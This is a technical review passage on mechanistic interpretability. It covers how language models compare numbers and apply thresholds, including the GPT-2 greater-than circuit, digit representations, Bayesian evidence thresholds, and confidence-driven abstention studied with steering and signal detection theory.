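In linebreaking, a model must estimate two quantities before it can compare them. The comparison itself is easier to study when the prompt contains the numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced the first detailed circuit for this kind of task.

They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all end years after the start year and subtracting the probabilities of all the others. Across 10,000 prompts with different nouns, centuries and start years, the score averaged 81.7% out of a possible 100%. The probabilities rose abruptly just after the start year and fell again 15 to 20 years later,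 probably because few wars or pilgrimages last longer.

The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible, with copies of the prompts in which the start year ended in 01. Once patched, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01 instead. If that component matters, the model makes more mistakes.

The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects on the output. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 supply them with the start year by attending to it from the last position and writing a vector that by itself would favour repeating "32". The MLPs turn this peak at 32 into a preference for the years above 32.

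| MLP layer | Fall in performance when its direct effect is patched | Fall when its effect through later MLPs is patched | End years its output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | The start year itself |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Years after the start year |
| 11 | not reported | none possible | Roughly the 50 years after the start year |

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the correct start year along the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model the prompts ending in 01. The score was 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the original. When they swapped these inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for this task, and the model can't do the task without it.

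### How many neurons form one threshold

Write y for the start year and z for a possible end year. Neuron k adds

a_k(y) · d_k(z)

to the logit of z, where a_k(y) is the neuron's activation and d_k(z) is the dot product of its fixed output vector with the unembedding vector of z. The start year can change the size of this contribution but not its shape across the end years. Since the cutoff has to move with the start year, no single neuron can produce it.

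A group of neurons can together produce a cutoff that moves with the start year. Suppose nine neurons have thresholds at 10, 20, ..., 90. Each becomes active when the start year reaches its threshold, and then lowers the scores of all end years up to that threshold. If the start year is 32, the neurons for 10, 20 and 30 are active, so they lower the scores of years up to 30 but miss 31 and 32. More neurons with more closely spaced thresholds would make the cutoff more precise.

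GPT-2's neurons are less orderly, but their effects add up in a similar way. Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP separately and found that most had almost no effect. The ten most important neurons each raised the logits of some years and lowered those of others, and their combined effect roughly reproduced the threshold. Including more neurons made the threshold sharper.

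It is less clear how the neurons use the start year. In the first two principal components of the MLP inputs, the start years lie in order along an arc, like the feature manifolds described earlier. But removing those dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all linearly decodable information about the year from the attention heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. The neurons are nonlinear, so they could still use information that a linear probe can't detect.

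The circuit also works on some other prompts. GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a range of prices when every connection outside the circuit was ablated. But given "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same circuit and predicted later years instead of earlier ones. On "1732 is smaller than 17", it used other components and repeated 32. The circuit therefore does not amount to a general understanding of "greater than", and Hanna and colleagues place it somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

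### Features for the same task

The AI interpretability company Goodfire later studied this task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a form of dictionary learning that imitates the MLPs, with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. Each feature reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the output of that MLP and all later ones. The researchers selected the features that were most influential on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then tested them on about a hundred start years.

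| Feature | Start years for which it affects the output | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Mostly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, including wrong ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Some features have narrow ranges, like entries in a lookup table, but this may be weak evidence for the memorisation account. Goodfire selected these features on a prompt with the start year 1711, which would explain why several respond to years near 11. A prompt with 1781 would probably have turned up others. Feature 349410 also has a wider range than the table suggests, since in ordinary text it is active before many numbers under 30.

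The feature for even years is, surprisingly, most active before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Another feature makes multiples of five more likely. Neither is needed to decide which years come later, but writers prefer some end years to others, and a model that predicts text has to learn those preferences too.

### Comparing birth years that the prompt leaves out

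Answering a question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is more like linebreaking, because the model must supply both numbers itself. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on such questions about birth years, death years and latitudes, using only people and places for which the model could give the correct number. With the best of ten phrasings, the model answered about 75% of the questions about years correctly, but only 56% of those about latitude, where guessing would give 50%.

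They looked for the numbers in the model's states using partial least squares, which, unlike principal component analysis, looks for directions that vary together with a chosen quantity. For birth years, the first direction is proportional to

sum over all people of (birth year − average year) · (state − average state)

A person born long after the average birth year contributes strongly in one direction, and a person born long before it contributes in the opposite direction. Five such directions predicted all three quantities with an R-squared above 0.8.

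To test whether the model uses this information, they steered the state at the second name along the first direction and counted how often the answer changed. As a control, they steered along a random direction. For birth and death years, steering along the first direction changed clearly more answers than steering along the random one. For latitude the gap was small, perhaps because the model's accuracy was already near chance before steering. The paper reports these effects only as curves over the layers, with no overall rate.

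The effect disappeared about halfway through the model. In Mistral 7B, where the researchers tested only birth years, it peaked around layer 11 and was gone by layer 16. This would make sense if the model has already copied the year to later positions by then, since changing it at the name would no longer affect the answer. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar cutoff, but it got at most 58% of the birth comparisons right, so changes in its answers are harder to interpret.

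Counting changed answers is also a lenient test because it doesn't check whether an answer changes at the right point. Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so when the model is asked whether Cristiano was born first, moving Messi's year back by one should leave the answer at "yes", and moving it back by three should change it to "no". The direction may be too imprecise for a two-year gap, since its R-squared is only known to be above 0.8, but El-Shangiti and colleagues could have checked this with people born decades apart.

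### Heads that write yes or no

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Each model answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers then swapped the two numbers, which reverses the correct answer, and patched the output of one attention head at a time from the "yes" version into the "no" version. They scored each patch on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch fully restored the "yes" version's result.

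| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Its score | Score of the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

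In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads are in layer 24. The first principal component of each head's output separates the "yes" prompts from the "no" prompts. Steering each output along this component shifted log p(Yes) − log p(No) roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, and large shifts often changed the answer.

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the heads add to the decision rather than act as a hard threshold. This conclusion holds for how later layers use the heads' output. But steering starts after a head has computed its output, so it can't show whether a nonlinear step produced that output.

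The researchers also argue that these heads create the yes-or-no signal. The two groups of prompts overlap in the first two principal components of the residual stream before layer 24 and are separate after it. In Llama they are already separate at layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they begin to separate around layer 18. The researchers therefore describe the signal in those two models as earlier and more distributed.

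A plot of the first two principal components can't show that information is absent. Suppose a state has three independent coordinates with variances of 100, 50 and 1, and the answer determines only the third, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The plot would show the "yes" and "no" states completely mixed, although a linear readout of the third coordinate would separate them perfectly. The Qwen models may therefore contain the answer before layer 24 (or the corresponding layer), in a direction with little variance. Training a linear classifier at every layer and testing it on new pairs of numbers would check this.

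The paper's own scores also make Llama look less different from the Qwen models. Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its next one, compared with 1.8 times in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B both lack a clearly strongest head. The top two heads in Qwen3-1.7B score almost the same, while Gemma differs from the other models because all of its scores are low. The evidence that Llama differs from the Qwen models therefore comes mostly from the principal component plots.

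### Adding two numbers in a plane

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of how a model compares two numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one solved example, followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model computes the answer in four steps.

1. By layer 13, the state at each number varies along one direction that represents the number's size on a roughly logarithmic scale.
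2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where it gets a direction of its own.
3. The state at that position now contains the sum v₁ · f₁(first number) + v₂ · f₂(second number), and a straight line in the plane of v₁ and v₂ separates the two possible answers.
4. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 turn the position in this plane into a single direction that indicates which number is larger.

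The sum in the third step is an additive representation, like the one that Gurnee and colleagues constructed for the room left and the next word's length. Here the researchers also tested it by replacing the two parts separately. This changed the model's answers almost as often as replacing the whole plane, so the model appears to use the parts as a sum.

They also set both coordinates together, using nine sizes for each number, and recorded which number the model named. The boundary between the model's two answers ran roughly parallel to the separating line. Nobody has reported this kind of joint intervention for the final hyperplane in linebreaking.

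The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, an angle of about 95 degrees. Random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.017, so the two are slightly more opposed than expected by chance. In the noise calculation for linebreaking, opposed axes helped a model that reads only the difference, but this angle would reduce the variance of the difference by only 7%.

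The states for different numbers also lie on a curve, but the model doesn't seem to need the curve for this comparison. Replacing the part of the first number's state along one direction was enough to change the answer in 94% of new cases. The researchers found this direction with distributed alignment search. This method can produce misleading results, but a second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction.

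This is consistent with the account of linebreaking. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs fine resolution over 150 counts, and its boundary heads need curves to respond at a particular distance from the end of a line. In the Qwen experiments, the two numbers always had different first digits and were more than 10 apart. A single direction may be precise enough to compare 60 and 10 but not 61 and 62.

The paper identifies 12 neurons that do much of the final comparison, six in each of the two MLPs. The neurons in layer 14 respond only in limited cases, such as when both numbers are small or close together, and those in layer 15 combine their outputs into comparisons that work over the whole range. Holding these 12 neurons at their original values made the patches considerably less effective. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these parts are sufficient to control the answer, since the model may have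 other routes that can produce it without them.

The plane determines which number the model picks, but not which digits it writes. When the researchers copied the size of the first number from a prompt with 99 and 61 into one with 12 and 61, the model answered 12. A later part of the network must look up the chosen number's digits. With three numbers, the model computes at the second and third numbers whether each is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 brings these results together at the last token.

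These results suggest that the heads Bhardia and colleagues found may only copy a finished answer to the last position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs finish the comparison at the second number by layer 15, while the head that scored highest in their study is in layer 18 and writes to the last position. Copying would also explain why the last position shows no separation until such a head has run. The two studies used different prompts, however, so this is only a possibility.

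### Errors that follow the digits

A model that compares sizes should make most of its mistakes on numbers that are close together. Levy and Geva (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, using pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in exactly one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Average gap between the numbers | Wrong answers |
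|---|---|---|
| Units | 3.7 | 6% |
| Tens | 37 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 367 | 8% |

Noisy estimates of size can't explain these results. If the noise were bell-shaped and caused 8% errors at a gap of 367, it would cause about 49% errors at a gap of 3.7, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the model did slightly better on the small gaps than on the large ones.

Levy and Geva suggest that the model stores each digit separately on a circle. They trained probes that map the state of a number to the point

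(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

for each digit t. Reading off every digit in this way gave the correct number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Treating the whole number as one position on a large circle worked less than 1% of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so the digits are not a direct result of how it splits up text. The circle for the last digit has the same period of 10 as one of the waves in the number helix.

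The researchers also moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example, and had the model complete prompts like "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. Steering along a linear size direction worked in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but they are probably not the only place where the model stores the number, since so few results were exact.

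Misread digits don't fully explain the comparison errors either. If the model compared digits from left to right and misread each one equally often, it should do worst on pairs that differ only in the units. For 512 and 518, a mistake in any of the three digits can reverse the order, whereas for 512 and 812, only a mistake in the hundreds digit can. But the error rate was highest for pairs that differ only in the hundreds. Levy and Geva have good evidence against a pure size code, but their results don't establish how the model compares two numbers.

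*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also finds that size estimates alone are too imprecise. Its probes predict the logarithm of each number. Comparing these predictions to decide which number is larger became less reliable when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. Classifiers trained directly on the comparison generally did better, and much better in four of seven open models. The states of those four models therefore seem to contain the result of a comparison the model has already made, more precisely than the size probes could.

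This matters for the other experiments because the larger number usually has the larger first digit. Two four-digit numbers drawn at random from 1,000 to 9,999 have different first digits 89% of the time, so a model that compared only the first digits and guessed on ties would be right 94% of the time. All six models in the study by Bhardia and colleagues did better than that, so they must use more than the first digit. But most of the prompts used to compute the patching scores would not show how the models use the other digits.

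### Where the nonlinear step happens

| Task | Nonlinear work before the comparison | Where the comparison happens |
|---|---|---|
| End years in GPT-2 small | Little needed, since heads copy the start year | MLPs 9 to 11 |
| Birth years in Llama 3 8B | Recalling each year from a name | Not located |
| "Is 1923 > 1987?" in Qwen2.5-3B | Not located | Layer 24 heads or earlier |
| Larger of two numbers in Qwen2.5-7B | Putting each number on a size scale | MLPs 14 and 15, after an addition |
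| Linebreaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Estimating room and word length | Late break predictors, or a linear readout of a sum |

The form of the answer explains some of these differences. In GPT-2's task, an additive score can't work. If the logit of end year z were f(y) + g(z), where y is the start year, the softmax would cancel f(y) because it is the same for every end year. The model would then give the same probabilities after 1732 as after 1781. It needs terms that depend on both years, such as the products a_k(y) · d_k(z) from the MLP neurons.

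A yes-or-no answer doesn't have this requirement, because the margin between "yes" and "no" can be f(first number) + g(second number), and a linear readout is enough once both numbers are on matching scales. When the model must name the larger number, it also has to look up that number's digits. A signal that depends only on which number is larger is more useful for this lookup than one that grows with the difference between them. As with the break predictors, this may be why Qwen2.5-7B uses a nonlinear step even though a straight line already separates the cases.

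The heads in Qwen2.5-3B could be doing any of three things. If they attend equally to both numbers regardless of the numbers' values, they can only add the two contributions, and their output along the first principal component should grow with the gap between the numbers. If they select the larger number, their attention should shift when the numbers are swapped. If they copy an answer computed earlier, that answer should be readable at the second number before layer 24, and the heads' output should depend little on the size of the gap.

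## How do thresholds on evidence and on confidence work?

In linebreaking and number comparison, the model compares two quantities, but in other yes-or-no choices it compares a single quantity with a constant. For example, a model may have to decide which of two explanations fits the evidence better, or whether it is confident enough to answer a question. Statistics gives an exact best rule for such choices, so researchers can check a model against it.

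### The best rule needs only one number

Suppose some data x came from one of two sources, H₀ or H₁. Bayes's rule gives

log [P(H₁ | x) / P(H₀ | x)] = log [p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₀)] + log [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, Λ(x), which measures how much better H₁ explains the data than H₀ does. The other term reflects how common each source is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best choice is H₁ whenever the sum is positive, that is, when Λ(x) exceeds log [P(H₀)/P(H₁)]. This threshold is 0 if the sources are equally common and 2.2 if H₀ is nine times as common. It also shifts if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with the same rate of false alarms detects H₁ more often than a threshold on Λ(x) does.

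The data may have thousands of coordinates, but the best decision is always a threshold on the single number Λ. However, Λ can be a nonlinear function of the data. Take a point x with d independent coordinates, all Gaussian with mean zero, whose standard deviation is σ₀ under H₀ and σ₁ under H₁. Then

log p(x | σ) = −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − |x|²/(2σ²)

and subtracting the expression for σ₀ from the one for σ₁ gives

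Λ(x) = d · log(σ₀/σ₁) + (|x|²/2) · (1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

With standard deviations of 1 and 2, this is −0.693d + 0.375|x|². If both sources are equally common, we should choose the wider one when |x|² is greater than about 1.85d. This boundary lies between the average values of |x|², which are d for the narrow source and 4d for the wide one.

In 16 dimensions, this rule is right 97% of the time. No hyperplane in x gets more than 58% right, because both groups of points have the same centre and the true boundary is a sphere. But once a layer computes |x|² and writes it along one direction of the residual stream, the same rule becomes a linear threshold.

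### Running the test from examples

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to make such decisions. Each input had 32 labelled points from two unknown sources, followed by an unlabelled point to classify. The sources changed with every input, so the model had to infer the rule from the labelled points.

In the variance task, both sources had mean zero, and their standard deviations were random numbers between 0.5 and 3. In the shifted-mean task, the sources had a standard deviation of 1 and were centred on k + μ and k − μ, where μ was a random vector of length one and k was a random shift. The log-likelihood ratio in this task is 2μ · (x − k), which is linear in x. The researchers compared the model with an oracle that computes Λ from the true parameters.

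| | Shifted means | Different variances |
|---|---|---|
| Λ as a function of x | linear | quadratic |
| Accuracy of the model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Linear correlation of the model's output with Λ | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation with Λ | not reported | 0.98 |

In the variance task, the output ranked the points almost the same way as Λ but flattened out at the extremes, which explains the low linear correlation. Rank correlation and AUC don't test whether the threshold is in the right place, but accuracy does, and it was within about a percentage point of the oracle's.

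In the shifted-mean task, the oracle is given μ and k but the model has to estimate them, which could explain the larger gap between the model and the oracle. With 16 examples from each source, the best estimate of μ is half the difference between the two averages. Its error has a variance of 1/32 in each of the 16 coordinates, so the expected squared error is 0.5, while μ has a squared length of 1. By my calculation, even the best possible rule that has to estimate μ and k would classify only about 79% of new points correctly, and the model's accuracy is within a percentage point of that. Chaudhry and Gadkari instead interpret the gap as a sign that the model only approximates the test in this task.

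In the variance task, each source provides about 256 coordinates, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 4%, so knowing the true value helps little. The difference between the two gaps may be due more to the oracle than to how the model handles linear and nonlinear problems.

When the shifts k were three times as large as in training, the model's accuracy dropped to 64.7%, while a rule that estimates k from the examples and subtracts it would still reach about 79%. The model had evidently learned a rule that works well only over the range of shifts used in training.

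Chaudhry and Gadkari applied the final readout to the intermediate states to find out when the decision forms. In the shifted-mean task, the result already correlated with Λ after the early layers, but in the variance task the correlation stayed near zero until the final output. Some first-layer attention heads in the shifted-mean task wrote in nearly the same direction as the final decision (cosines above 0.7), while none in the variance task had a cosine above 0.26. The researchers suggest that the heads contribute directly to the decision in the linear problem, while the nonlinear one needs an intermediate step such as computing |x|².

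The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The early layers could hold |x|² in a direction that the final readout ignores, so ablating that direction would be a better test. The task was also easier than it would be for a language model, because each example shared a token with its label. When the researchers put the example and label in separate tokens, accuracy stayed at chance.

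### Thresholds other than zero

In these experiments, the two sources were equally common and all mistakes counted equally, so the right threshold on Λ was always zero. Rescaling the scores doesn't change decisions made with a threshold of zero, but with any other threshold the model also needs the right scale.

A second set of small models shows how the scale can go wrong. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers on groups of three tokens, which stood for a cause and its two effects in random order. Each effect matched the cause with a fixed probability p. If p is 0.8, one effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by ln 4, or 1.39. Two effects that agree shift them by 2.77, and two that disagree cancel out.

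The models added this evidence in an unusual way. Attention averaged the two effects, so the state had the same value along the relevant direction after one effect as after two that agreed. But the whole state was shorter after two effects, so the final normalisation made the score larger. On combinations held out of training, the state didn't shrink enough and the log-odds fell short of the correct value. This error doesn't affect decisions with a threshold of zero, but it could reverse them with a threshold of 2.2.

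Larger models also misjudge how far to move. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were by a human or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes's rule, this change should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The log-odds of the base models rose by less than this, while those of most post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, rose by more. The models therefore respond to the base rate in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

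### When is a model confident enough to answer?

Declining to answer a question is also a threshold decision. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > c/(1 + c)

If mistakes cost three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

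Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models follow a rule of this kind. They turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used 1,000 questions for the main experiments and another 1,000 for calibration. The study had four phases:

1. The models answered every question, with no option to decline. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, after rescaling the logits so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. In a separate run, they also asked each model to rate its answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
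2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence on 500 questions.
4. The researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated level, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The researchers measured confidence in the first phase, where the option to decline could not influence it. For the second phase, they fitted a logistic curve that uses this confidence to predict how likely a model is to decline. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model declines half of the time.

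| Model | Questions declined in phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence declines half of the time (phase 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 67% |

By the formula above, a threshold of 77% means treating a mistake as 3.3 times as important as a correct answer, and 38% means 0.6 times as important. These values partly reflect the prompt, in which the researchers told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but left it out because it declined only 4% of the questions.

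The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is uncertain. In the supplement, the regression on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts the threshold at 56%. The 77% comes from a regression that also includes question difficulty, but difficulty barely improved the fit and shouldn't move the threshold that far.

The curve is also gradual. Near the threshold, ten more points of confidence lower GPT-4o's chance of declining by about 12 points.

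Kumaran and colleagues tested three alternatives to confidence as explanations for when the models decline to answer: the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs), how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. In a regression that included confidence and all three alternatives, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99 for GPT-4o, about ten times that of any alternative. But confidence is far from a complete explanation, since by itself it had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the same rate for every question.

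### What the two measures of confidence leave out

The verbal ratings were worse than the calibrated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of which questions the model would decline. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.43.

Kumaran and colleagues then trained linear probes on the state of Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. The probes predicted the calibrated confidence with an R-squared of 0.58 and the verbal rating with an R-squared of 0.39. Adding the other measure to a probe's input improved its prediction by less than 0.003. The researchers conclude that both measures are lossy readouts of a richer internal state.

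The two measures would be expected to miss some of the information in the state, since the state has thousands of coordinates and each measure is a single number. After the researchers accounted for both measures, the state still predicted which questions Gemma would decline, with an AUC of 0.77. A probe for correctness added nothing, so the extra information isn't better knowledge of which answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is. The threshold may vary between questions, so that the model is more cautious about some topics than others at the same level of confidence.

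### Did the estimate change, or the threshold?

If a model answers whenever its confidence C exceeds a threshold T, raising C by ten points has the same effect on its choices as lowering T by ten points. The same is true of any linear threshold: steering a state h by αv raises its score w · h − t by αw · v, and so does lowering t by αw · v. From the choices alone, we can't tell whether v changed the estimate or offset the constant t.

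Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, solves part of this problem. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models that must decide whether to act, for example by using a tool. Let H be the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, and F the share in which it acts when it shouldn't. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are

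d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is 2 and c is 0. If a model becomes more ready to act, so that H rises to 93% and F to 31%, d′ is still 2 but c falls to −0.5. Sensitivity measures how well the model's scores separate the two kinds of case, and shifting the threshold can't improve it. For example, moving the threshold would not have corrected the models in Laubrock's study, which often gave higher "AI" scores to human texts than to AI-written ones, although probes could distinguish the two.

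But the theory can't separate a threshold from an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount in every case, because both change only c. Dong and colleagues also show that a third cause, a tendency to say "Yes", can look the same. They asked models whether it was wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and trained each model to imitate a steered copy of itself. The trained models were more likely to say that using the tool was wise, with no significant change in sensitivity. However, most of this shift changed sign when the question was whether using the tool would be a mistake, because the models had mainly become more likely to say "Yes".

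Steering can also change sensitivity and the criterion together. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), steering a building-damage assessment model towards fear lowered the criterion, c, from 1.35 to −0.16 and sensitivity, d′, from 1.52 to 1.03. When Dong and colleagues steered models directly, they considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Their results therefore show that some strengths keep sensitivity within that range, but not that steering generally does.

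### How the confidence study separates them

In the third phase, steering had a large effect on Gemma. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. To find out why, Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the routes by which it might occur. They measured two routes:

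- **Confidence:** the change in the probability of the best real answer, minus the change in the probability of declining.
- **Policy:** the change in how often the model declines at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

The confidence route accounted for 67% of the effect and the policy route for 26%. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

The measure of confidence is hard to interpret because it includes the probability of declining, which is close to the decision itself. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.36, the other three answers have 0.24 together, and declining has 0.40. A pure change of threshold would lower only the logit for declining. If that halves the weight of declining relative to the answers, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The best answer still has 60% of the probability given to real answers, so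 the relative probabilities of the answers haven't changed. Yet the measure of confidence rises by 0.24, because the best answer gains 0.09 and declining loses 0.15. A good deal of the 67% could therefore come from a change of threshold.

The researchers' method of building the steering vector has the same problem. They took the average state for 25 questions on which the best answer was far ahead of declining and subtracted the average for 25 on which it was only slightly ahead. Either a difference in confidence or a difference in readiness to decline would produce this contrast.

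The fourth phase approaches the question from the other side by changing the threshold through instructions. All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted their choices. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it declined half of the time was about

1.80 · confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a factor of 1 and no constant. GPT-4o gave its own confidence too much weight but was also very cautious overall. By this formula, it would decline more than half of the time at any confidence below 54%, even with a stated threshold of zero.

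Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma decline most often at a 100% threshold, so Gemma's result shows what it can do with a suitable prompt, not how it usually responds.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the instructions change the threshold and leave the confidence estimate essentially unchanged. They measured confidence before giving any instruction, so its continued predictive value shows that the models still use something related to it, but not that the internal estimate stayed the same. The probabilities in the fourth phase did change with the stated threshold, but they also depend on the option to decline, so they can't show whether the estimate itself changed.

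Other predictions that depend on the estimate but not on the threshold could settle it. Mohammadpour and Franke used such a check in their small models. They added a fixed amount to the state along the direction that represents the cause and looked at two predictions, one for the cause and one for an effect that hadn't appeared yet. If p is 0.8 and the cause is positive with a probability of 0.8, that effect should be positive with a probability of

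0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68

The two predictions moved together roughly as this rule requires. Changing the threshold for one would have left the other unchanged.

Researchers could try the same with Gemma by applying the steering vector to the prompts from the first phase, which have no option to decline. If the vector changes the estimate of confidence, it should change how the model divides probability among the four answers, and probably also its verbal rating. If the vector changes only the threshold, both should stay the same.
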